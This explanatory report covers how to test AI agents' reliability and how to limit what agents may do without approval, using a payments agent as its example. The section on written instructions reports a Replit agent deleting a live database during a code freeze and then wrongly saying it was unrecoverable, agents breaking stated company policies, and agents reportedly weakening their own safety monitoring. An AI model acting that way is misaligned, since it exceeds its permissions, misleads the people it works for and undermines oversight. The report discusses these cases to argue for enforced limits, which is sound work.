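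In the tracker, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has a consistency score of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14 agents, so the score means little without the accuracy figure. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. Agents were also more consistent in the kinds of actions they chose than in the order they took them.

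The tracker's most recent additions are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability rose much less, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. These scores are not comparable with those in the study's first version, which used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result.

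The study also covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent program for each, and a different program might give different results. Running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings companies use. The tracker has no results for the models released in autumn 2026.

### Why the average can hide changes

A benchmark score can stay almost the same from one run to the next while many individual results change. Suppose the company tests the payments agent on 400 invoices. The agent always gets 300 right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 100. Its expected score is 87.5%, with a standard deviation of only 1.25 points, because passes on some of the uncertain invoices offset failures on others. But about 50 invoices will switch between pass and fail from one full run to the next.

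Real agents' overall success rates are also steady. *MM-ToolSandBox* repeated its whole test three times, and the overall success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. A manager who saw only those overall rates might conclude that the agents had behaved the same way each time.

Averages can also hide the effects of an update. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on the ThinkingBox tasks. In digital banking, its average rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Of the 104 tasks, 69 improved, 28 got worse and seven stayed the same, though only 46 of the 97 changes were large enough to stand out from random variation. A company that updates its model should compare results task by task, starting with tasks that used to pass every time.

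### Rewording the request and renaming the fields

A tester can reword a request without changing its meaning and check that the final records stay the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it works even if nobody has written down the correct answer. If "please settle the attached" and "payment now due" lead the agent to pay different amounts on the same invoice, at least one payment is wrong.

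*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applied this idea to 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The changes included synonyms, different date formats, reordered instructions, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. Success fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heavier changes. This is weak evidence about current agents, because Gupta ran each configuration only twice and used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now very old.

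Rabanser and colleagues measured the effect of rewording by dividing the success rate on reworded tasks by the normal success rate. Across the 15 models in the tracker, this ratio ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. The researchers had a language model write the five rewordings of each task. A company that does the same should have a person read them, because a small change in wording can alter the task. For example, "pay this when you can" and "pay this today" may call for different payment dates.

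Testers can treat the systems the same way, by renaming a field from "account_no" to "iban", returning the fields in another order, or changing the date format. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with such changes, scoring from 0.82 to 1.00. Date formats deserve particular attention in payments because 04/03/2026 means 4 March in Britain and 3 April in the United States. An agent that misreads the date gets no error message and pays a month early or late.

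### Injecting faults

The tests so far have used stand-in systems that work properly. In a fault-injection test, a small program between the agent and its tools makes some requests fail on purpose. Engineers also call this chaos testing, after Chaos Monkey, a tool Netflix built in 2011 to cause failures in its own systems. A fault test can show whether an agent pays twice after losing its connection to the bank, which repeated runs under good conditions can't.

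Each fault needs its own expected result, because the correct response is sometimes to stop. A tester might write the following expected results for the payments agent.

| Fault | Example | Correct final records |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary error | The supplier register times out once | One payment, as usual |
| Lasting error | The bank's portal rejects every request | No payment, and a note to a clerk |
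| Plausible wrong value | The accounting system returns an amount that is 30% too high | No payment of the wrong amount |
| Lost reply | The bank accepts the payment, but its confirmation never arrives | Exactly one payment at the bank |

Studies of fault tolerance seem to disagree, largely because they inject different faults. When Rabanser and colleagues set a 20% chance of faults such as timeouts and login errors, 11 of the 15 models in the tracker kept at least 97% of their normal success rate. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect, with their agents' average score for completing tasks falling from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

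Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on about 14,000 failures reported for public tools using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. About 91% of the faults were permanent, so retrying the same request could not help, and some of the drop in performance was unavoidable. They call the mix a stress test, since people are more likely to report lasting faults than brief ones. They used only two open-weight models, and the larger one was no more fault-tolerant than the smaller. Even under these faults, the agents finished more than 90% of their runs, usually with much worse results, so a company that tracked only whether its agent finished would have missed most of the damage.

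Agents are less likely to notice a wrong value than an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, on 24 multi-step tasks. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of runs where a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs where it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without any injected fault. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference to detection. The payments company therefore can't rely on such an instruction and has to test with wrong amounts and account numbers.

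Kraishan's study also shows why fault tests need a fault-free baseline. When the same model ran the same task twice without faults, the two runs ended with identical records only 63.3% of the time. A tester who expected perfect agreement would blame the faults for differences that occur anyway. Only removing a tool clearly reduced recovery below this baseline, to 39.9%.

The most important fault to test for payments is a lost reply from the bank. The agent can't tell whether the bank received the request, so a retry may pay the supplier twice and giving up may leave the invoice unpaid. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted actions at chosen points and counted what happened in the receiving system. (Idempotency means that repeating a request has no further effect.) After a crash and a repeated request, the simpler set-ups performed the action more than once in 117 of 200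 cases, while a set-up with full protections never did. Xu counted from records separate from the agent software's own log, which may be incomplete after a crash. A test of the payments agent should likewise count payments at the simulated bank.

Rate limits, which cap how often a program may use a tool, can also cause failures. In Gupta's tests, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts but 93.75% of runs with rate limits, because they sometimes abandoned the task instead of waiting. Testers should also consider task length when choosing a fault rate. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that a fixed rate per step makes a fault more likely in longer tasks. At 20% per tool request, a task with two requests has a 36% chance of at least one fault, and a task with seven has a 79% chance.

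Sayali Patil, an infrastructure specialist, proposes a sequence for these tests in a guest article for VentureBeat. The tester first degrades one tool, then removes or corrupts some of the data, then adds a second agent that uses the same records, and finally combines several faults. The agent has to pass each stage before moving to the next. An agent that only makes recommendations can stop after the second stage, while one that takes irreversible actions needs all four and continued testing after launch. Patil offers no experimental evidence, but introducing faults one at a time makes it easier to tell which one caused a failure.

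### Reading the failed runs

The final records show that a run failed, and the trajectory helps to explain why. Microsoft sorted ThinkingBox's failed runs into four categories. On average, 77.5% involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. In 12.1% the agent changed the wrong record or entered a wrong value, in 7.9% the final reply was inadequate, and in 2.5% the agent never attempted the required change. The categories suggest different remedies, such as clearer error messages for the first and a limit on permitted changes for the second.

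In Yagubyan's study, six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, which gave 1,140 runs. Yagubyan compared the order of tools in each pair of runs by counting how many insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one sequence into the other. If an agent searches the register, checks the order and schedules a payment in one run but skips the check in another, the two runs differ by one step out of three and score 0.67. The average score was 0.87. The details that agents passed to their tools matched less often, averaging 0.69, so they are the place to start reading when comparing runs.

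Ambiguity was the main source of that variation. Scores were 0.72 for clear tasks and 0.52 for vague ones such as "Get me ready for the investor call". Most runs that diverge do so within the first two steps, so a reviewer can often find the cause by comparing how a failed run and a successful one began. An unusual start is a reason to read the run, but whether it passes should still depend on the final records. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which were already old when Yagubyan published in April 2026, so the scores may not apply to current agents.

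Toloka's results suggest that when an agent fails the same task more than once, it often makes the same mistake, which would be less likely if failures came from random variation alone. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, May 2026) covers about 75,000 runs of 18 models on private business tasks, with a target of five runs per task. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 52% of tasks on all five runs. Among tasks that a model sometimes passed but failed at least twice, every failed run had the same wrong value in the same field about 74% of the time for GPT and Claude models, and 57% of the time for all 18 models together.

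In one task, GPT-5.5 had to process a refund for a holiday rental that had two bedrooms instead of the advertised three. It refunded $313 and wrote nearly identical notes in all five runs. But its reading of the refund policy varied, correctly classifying the refund as full in three runs and misclassifying it as partial in two.

Models from different companies also made the same errors. When two leading models from different developers failed the same task, they had at least one wrong value in common 74% of the time, compared with 32% for unrelated tasks in the same domain. A second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. If the payments company had another developer's model check each payment, both models might misread the policy in the same way.

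Newer versions improved mostly on the unstable tasks. They reliably passed 16–49% of the tasks that the old version had passed only sometimes, but only 1–7% of those it had failed every time. Each of the four upgrades also broke some tasks that the old version had passed reliably.

These figures probably overstate how often models share a real misunderstanding. If a field allows only "full" or "partial", two wrong answers have to match. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce identical "errors", and Toloka's audit flagged 187 tasks on which at least 12 models agreed with each other and disagreed with the key. Removing those tasks raised the leading models' scores by 12–14 points. Toloka sells testing and training data, so it has a commercial interest in finding stable errors that training could fix. Whatever the cause, if several runs or models make the same "mistake", the tester should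 check the expected answer and the wording of the policy before blaming the agent.

Toloka and Microsoft also disagree about the usual cause of failure. Most of ThinkingBox's failures involved tools. De la Gueronniere found that even in failed runs, agents got about 93% of routine fields, such as amounts and reference numbers, right, but only 77% of fields that depended on company policy. The choice of models may explain part of this difference, because Microsoft's average includes several weak models. In Toloka's data, weak models tended to fail visibly, through loops or malformed requests, while more than 90% of failures by GPT and Claude Opus models ended with a normal-looking run and a wrong record. A company that uses a leading model should therefore expect more failures that look like normal runs.

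### How many repetitions to run

The right number of runs depends on whether the company wants to know about particular tasks or about its work in general. For a particular task, only more runs make the estimate more precise. *RoboLab* (2026), a robotics benchmark, gives a margin of error for a task that succeeds about half the time of roughly 30 percentage points either way after ten runs and ten points after 100.

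For work in general, more tasks usually help more than extra runs. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average score as

(B + W / N) / M

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs of each. B measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks, and W is the average random variation within a task. More runs per task reduce only W / N, while more tasks reduce both parts of the error. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, and the company's budget covers 400 runs. With 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the standard error is 6.8 points. With 400 tasks and one run each, it is 2.5 points. A tester who treated the 20 runs of 20 tasks as 400 independent results would wrongly report a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 6.8.

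Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the value of repeated runs on 99 programming problems. The models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by at most 23%. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs per task, then spending the rest of the budget on new tasks. Agents that work in several steps may need more runs because their results are less consistent. GPT-5.4 got the same result on every run for only 34% of ThinkingBox tasks, although that test used 20 runs, which give more chances for a mixed result than five.

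Cost is another reason to run each task more than once. A new test task needs starting records, checks and a review by someone who knows the work, while repeating an existing task needs only computing time. Zhou and colleagues estimate that five runs per task are best when a new task costs about 88 times as much as a run. Toloka's study cost about $42,000, or 56 cents per run. At that price, five runs per task make sense if each new task costs about $50 to create.

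| Runs per task | Reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Gives a first idea of how much results vary and leaves money for more tasks | Misses many tasks that fail only occasionally |
| 5 | Matches the practice of Princeton, Toloka and STATE-Bench | A task that fails one time in ten still passes all five runs 59% of the time |
| 20 | Separates steady tasks from nearly steady ones, as in ThinkingBox | Costs four times as much as five runs |
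| 100 | Measures the success rate of a single task to within about ten points | Affordable only for a few important tasks |

Comparing two versions of an agent can take more runs than testing one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that detecting a two-point improvement on 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs of the whole set, and a one-point improvement about 36. Few companies need that precision. The payments company could run every task three times while it builds the test set and five times before a release. It could then run a task 20 or more times only if its results are mixed or a mistake would send money to the wrong account.

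## What test results can and cannot prove about rare failures

If the payments agent passes all 300 runs of a test, its error rate could still be well above zero, because 300 runs may be too few for a rare error to appear. The company can calculate how high the rate could be if the test invoices resemble the ones the agent will handle.

### The rule of three

If the agent gets a share p of invoices wrong, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

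(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula, known as the rule of three, to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong invoices this allows, at 2,000 a day |
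|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a week |

An agent with an error rate above 1% would pass all 300 runs less than 5% of the time. An agent that does pass them all may have a true error rate far below 1%, but 300 runs aren't enough to show that. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost about $17,000 at the 56 cents per run that Toloka paid. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

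*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for the chance that a program will keep running without failure. If the program has already run for a time t₀ without failure, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). It therefore has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ without failure. By the same formula, an agent that has processed 300 invoices without an error has a 13% chance of processing the next day's 2,000 without one. After 30,000 invoices without an error, the chance is 94%.

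### Why a representative sample is harder to get

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the test invoices are a random sample of the agent's future work. Suppose the 300 runs are 20 invoices processed 15 times each. If the agent gets the same invoices right or wrong every time, the company has in effect tested only 20 invoices, and the upper bound is about 14%.

Even a random sample contains few unusual cases. If 1% of invoices are credit notes in a foreign currency, a sample of 300 will include about three. The agent could get 63% of such credit notes wrong and still have a 5% chance of handling all three correctly. To show that its error rate on them is below 1%, the company would have to test 300 of them without finding an error. Rarer cases will probably be missing from the sample. A combination of three conditions that each independently affect 5% of invoices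 occurs once in 8,000 invoices, so a sample of 300 has less than a 4% chance of including it.

Past invoices can't include next month's new subsidiary or a change to the bank's portal, no matter how much computing time is available for testing. Staff may also have removed disputed or unreadable invoices before building the test set. If so, the bound applies only to invoices like the ones they kept.

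Engineers in other fields can often add a safety margin by designing a product for more stress than it will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent, because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events. They also note that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. A vendor's clean test results are therefore weak evidence about how its agent will handle another company's records.

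Agents' scores can differ greatly even between similar sets of tasks. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of about 77% for leading models on SWE-bench, a public set of software repair tasks, in February 2026, but 36% on a version with continually updated tasks. The models may have seen the older tasks in training, or the newer ones may be harder. In the paper's own tests, agents that coped well with reworded requests were brittle when the structure of the task changed, such as when the problem description was moved from the request to an issue tracker.

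### What pass^k shows about groups of tasks

An average error rate can also hide large differences between tasks. If the agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵢᵏ. Over M tasks,

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Mᵏ) / M

Raising the average success rate to the power k does not generally give pass^k, because two agents with the same average can have different pass^k values. Suppose an agent always succeeds on one task and succeeds 30% of the time on another. Its average is 65%, and its pass^20 is 50%. An agent that succeeds 65% of the time on both tasks has the same average, but its pass^20 is only 0.02%.

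The ThinkingBox results look much more like the first agent's. If all the tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5.4, its average of 65.36% would have given a pass^20 of 0.6536²⁰, or about 0.02%. The actual figure was 25.25%, so the agent was reliable on only some of the tasks.

The domain of the work explains little of this difference. Microsoft reports average success rates for GPT-5.4 ranging from 54.60% in consulting to 76.33% in retail. Even if every task had retail's average success rate, pass^20 would have been below 0.5%. Most of the variation must therefore be between tasks within the same domain.

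To find out which kinds of invoice the agent can safely handle, the company can sort the test results by features that are visible before a run starts, such as currency, document type, or whether the supplier has a duplicate record. Some kinds will look safe by luck, since a task with a 95% success rate passes all 20 runs 36% of the time. The company should test the apparently safe kinds again on fresh invoices and apply the rule of three only to the new results.

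### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers can also deliberately look for unsafe combinations of conditions. Suppose they list eight conditions with four possible values each, such as currency (euros, dollars, pounds or something else) and document type (invoice, credit note, part invoice or reminder). That gives 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. Running each one five times would cost about $184,000 at Toloka's price, and someone would also have to work out the expected results.

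Pairwise testing needs far fewer cases than testing every full combination, because it only has to cover each pair of values at least once. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 448 in total. Each case covers 28 of these, so a standard design needs only 32 cases. They would include a credit note in a foreign currency, the combination that the payments agent handles incorrectly. Each case still needs several runs. If an error occurs seven times in ten, a single run misses it 30% of the time and three runs miss it less than 3% of the time.

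Pairwise testing can miss errors that occur only when three or more conditions combine. The same list has 3,584 combinations of three values, and 32 cases can cover at most half of them. If the agent fails only on foreign credit notes from suppliers that have recently changed banks, the tests may not include that combination. The tests also cover only the conditions that somebody listed, so they won't include an old email that requires a second signature unless a tester thought of it.

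The company can't use the results to estimate the live error rate, because the 32 cases are deliberately unusual. If four of them fail, the company has found four problems to investigate, but it can't conclude that the agent gets 12.5% of invoices wrong.

### Running several agents and taking a vote

If tests can't rule out rare errors, a company might try to remove them by processing each invoice several times and taking the majority answer. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for the agent software developer Lyzr, argue for this approach in *The Six Sigma Agent*.

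Their system breaks a job into small steps and runs each step five times, using models from different companies. It groups answers with the same meaning, such as "$5M" and "$5,000,000", and picks an answer from the largest group. When a vote is contested, it adds more runs, up to 13 in total. In one example, the system checked an invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract. One run added up a column incorrectly, but the others outvoted it, and the system found an overcharge of $234.18.

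If each run has an independent 5% chance of error, a majority of five is wrong only when at least three runs are wrong:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

On 2,000 invoices a day, voting would reduce errors from 100 to about two. Five cheap models would also make fewer errors than one expensive model with a 1% error rate.

Shared errors remove most of this gain. Patel and colleagues give a formula for the error rate when the runs' mistakes are correlated. For five runs, it becomes

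(1 − ρ) × 0.12% + ρ × 5%

The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the runs always fail together. The table shows the formula's results for the reported correlations.

| Voters | Correlation | Error rate after a vote of five | Wrong invoices a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.12% | 2 |
| Models from different companies | 0.08 | 0.5% | 10 |
| One model, with temperature variation | 0.18 | 1.0% | 20 |
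| One model, without it | 0.42 | 2.2% | 43 |

Adding voters reduces only the first part of the formula. With a correlation of 0.08, the error rate never falls below about 0.4%, however many agents vote. Patel and colleagues state that voting can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but at that level their own formula gives an error rate of almost 5%, hardly better than a single run.

The paper's main result, 3.4 errors per million steps, is weaker evidence than it appears, because the appendix derives it from the formula for independent errors, not from a count of actual mistakes. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 880,000 steps without an error.

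Errors can be correlated just because some cases are hard. Suppose 10% of invoices are so confusing that every run has a 50% chance of getting them wrong, and the agent never errs on the rest. The average error rate is again 5%. If the wrong runs agree with each other, a majority vote is also wrong on half of the confusing invoices, so voting doesn't reduce the error rate. On the foreign credit notes that the agent gets wrong seven times in ten, a vote of five would be wrong 84% of the time.

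Software engineers found the same problem when they had separate teams write the same program. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that if one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail too. Toloka found that leading models from different developers often enter the same wrong value, which suggests that agents have this problem too.

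A company can't easily prove that its own agents fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each software version fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Voting still helps against random errors, and a split vote is a useful warning that a case may be difficult. In the financial tasks that Patel and colleagues describe, about 8% of steps had a contested vote. The agents have to vote before any of them acts, since five agents that each scheduled a payment could pay the supplier five times.

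### How reliability falls with task length

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, with three runs of each. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them.

| Time a person would need | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% |
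| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The number of steps in a task may matter more than the time it takes a person. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partial completion, code editing scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need four to eight tool requests, compared with 15–25 for a programming task of similar length.

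Khanal and colleagues conclude that as tasks get longer, success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. The averages only partly support this, because the models did no worse on the longest tasks than on the next longest.

A model's results on short tasks can also be a poor guide to its results on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but came fourth on the longest, with 66.7%. The company should therefore test its agent on jobs as long as the real ones. Giving the agent a notepad for saving facts did not improve any model's partial-credit score on the longer tasks. These models are old, so the percentages probably understate what current agents can do.

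Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long jobs into shorter ones, but this may help only if something checks each part. DeepSeek V3 passed 92.9% of the shortest tasks, so it would complete four in a row about 75% of the time, which is less than its 79.8% success rate on the longest tasks. If failures were random, a check caught every one, and the agent could retry each failed part once, it would complete all four 98% of the time.

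### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced an extreme version of this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A single copy that just met this limit would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

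Fixing errors as they appear improves reliability less and less over time, because testers tend to find the most frequent errors first. Littlewood and Strigini examined data from a command and control system in which almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier runs without failures are weaker evidence about the repaired program. The same applies when a company rewrites its agent's instructions or changes the model.

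A payments agent doesn't need the reliability of a flight-control system, and the company can test it faster than real invoices arrive. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can establish very high reliability in a slow system if each test is quick. Many companies can run 30,000 simulated invoices.

When testers can simulate huge numbers of cases, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation and the pass-or-fail check are correct, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). If the simulated bank accepts a date format that the real bank rejects, even 30,000 clean runs will not reveal the error. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

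The acceptable error rate for the payments company depends on what an error would cost. The company handles about 500,000 invoices a year, so an upper bound of one error in 10,000 still allows about 50 wrong payments a year. That may be acceptable if each is small and easy to recover, but not if one of them could be a ten-million-euro transfer to a fraudster.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

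To learn more from a limited number of test cases, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each query will produce a particular bad output, instead of recording only a pass or fail. They can do this even if a single attempt would probably produce a good output.

Jones and colleagues then convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse, such as requests for dangerous chemical instructions, were within a factor of ten of the true value.

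For payments, this method could identify risky invoices before any of them went wrong. But running 1,000 invoices 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, more than three times as many as the rule of three requires for a bound of one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues avoided most of these runs by reading the probabilities of specific outputs directly from the model, which is much harder for an agent that takes many steps. Their forecasts also assume that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution, so the company would still need a representative sample.

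*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such forecasts from methods that estimate the probability of one specific event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes one of these methods, importance sampling. The researchers draw outputs from a distribution in which the failure is more common, then correct for the difference. For example, if 10% of these outputs are failures, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimated failure rate is one in 10,000.

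*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. As the model generates text, the method repeatedly shifts sampling towards the partial outputs that seem most likely to end in the failure. It identifies these outputs from the model's internal representations, which a company that rents its model usually can't see.

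Both methods need a definition of the failure before sampling starts, so neither can estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has thought to define. They might help a model's developer estimate how often an agent would pay a known duplicate invoice, and importance sampling may also show how the agent comes to do so.

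## How to limit what an agent may do without approval

Since tests can't rule out rare errors, a company also has to limit the damage an error can do. An authority limit is a rule, enforced outside the model, that sets which actions an agent may take without approval, how large they may be, and how often it may take them. To set these limits, the company first needs a list of everything the agent can do.

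### Listing and sorting the actions

The list should be based on the agent's tools, because a job description leaves too much out. A payments agent may normally use only five or six operations, but its connector to the accounting system may offer dozens, including deleting records. Some operations need more than one entry. For example, paying a supplier's usual account and paying an account added yesterday use the same tool, but the second is much riskier.

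For each action, the company asks whether the action is reversible, how much it could cost and whom it affects. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, recommends a similar classification by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest of these to estimate for rare errors, so sorting by consequences first is safer. The company then decides whether the agent may take the action freely, within a cap, only after approval, or not at all. For the payments agent, the result might look like this.

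| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible cost | Who is affected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order or a past payment | Nothing to undo | None directly | Nobody | Free |
| Put an invoice on hold | Yes | Late fees | The supplier | Cap: three days |
| Pay a supplier's established account | Only until the bank sends the money | The amount paid | The company | Cap on size and daily total |
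| Pay a new or changed account | Rarely, once the money has gone | The amount paid | The company and the supplier | Tighter cap, with approval above it |
| Email a supplier | No | Disclosure of private data | Any supplier named in the email | Cap: replies to registered addresses only |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not payments already sent | Every later payment | The supplier | Approval |
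| Delete payment records or edit its own limits | Perhaps not | Hard to bound | Everyone who relies on the records | Never |

The software should refuse anything that is not on the list. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes limits for agents that trade shares. It requires refusal of any request outside the agreed scope, even if the model, the tool and the account could all carry it out.

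The joint guidance adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Letting an agent pay suppliers on its own goes beyond that advice, which is a reason to start with very low payment caps.

### Why a written instruction is not a limit

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to write the rule into its instructions, but these are only part of the text the model receives, so they make a forbidden action less likely but not impossible. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and illustrates it with a well-known incident from July 2025.

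Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose tools write software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway. SaaStr said the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and that the agent had received eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin later restored it.

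Most of the published detail comes from Lemkin's own posts, and the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is generated text, so neither establishes why the model issued the command. The reason the command worked is clearer. The application used one database for both development and live data, the agent had direct access to it, and nothing in Replit's system could enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating the two databases automatically, which is much stronger protection than another warning to the agent would have been. Replit's documentation now says that later development changes don't directly modify live data.

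*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) measures how much written rules reduce policy violations. Five models each received 60 office requests that would break a company policy if carried out as asked, such as sharing a folder that contained a restricted file. The models broke policy in 95.3% of cases without the rules and 40.7% with them. With the rules, the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

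The test was harsh because the standing instructions told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, and the tools hid facts such as which file was restricted. Some violations were therefore due to missing information. The models are also several generations old, but newer agents can still misjudge what an instruction permits. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

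### Checking each tool call against a fixed policy

An agent can act only through tool requests, so the company can put a program, often called a gate, between the model and the tools. The gate checks each request against a fixed policy before the tool runs. Suppose the model requests a payment of $4,800 to an account that the supplier registered last week. The gate reads the amount and account number from the request, looks up when the account was registered, and counts the payments to new accounts over the past 24 hours. If the payment is within every limit, the gate passes it to the bank. Otherwise, the gate rejects the payment or holds it for a clerk to review, and sends the model an error message naming the rule that the payment broke.

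The approval check has to examine the request itself, because the agent's explanation may not match it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, points out that an agent can reason correctly about a transaction and still get the units wrong when it writes the instruction.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) built a gate of this kind and tested it on a simulated customer-service desk. The gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent writes that a manager has approved a transfer, the gate ignores the statement. In the airline tasks, 66.3% of the changes the agent tried to make broke a policy rule without the gate, compared with 2.6% with it. In the retail tasks, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also made fewer changes with the gate, 116 instead of 353, but it didn't complete fewer tasks.

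The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish prohibitions, which block an action while a condition is true, from preconditions, which block it until a condition is true. If the register doesn't record whether anyone has confirmed a supplier's new bank details, the prohibition "do not pay if the details are unconfirmed" lets the payment through, because the gate has no record that they are unconfirmed. The precondition "do not pay until a clerk has confirmed the details" stops the payment because the gate has no record of a confirmation.

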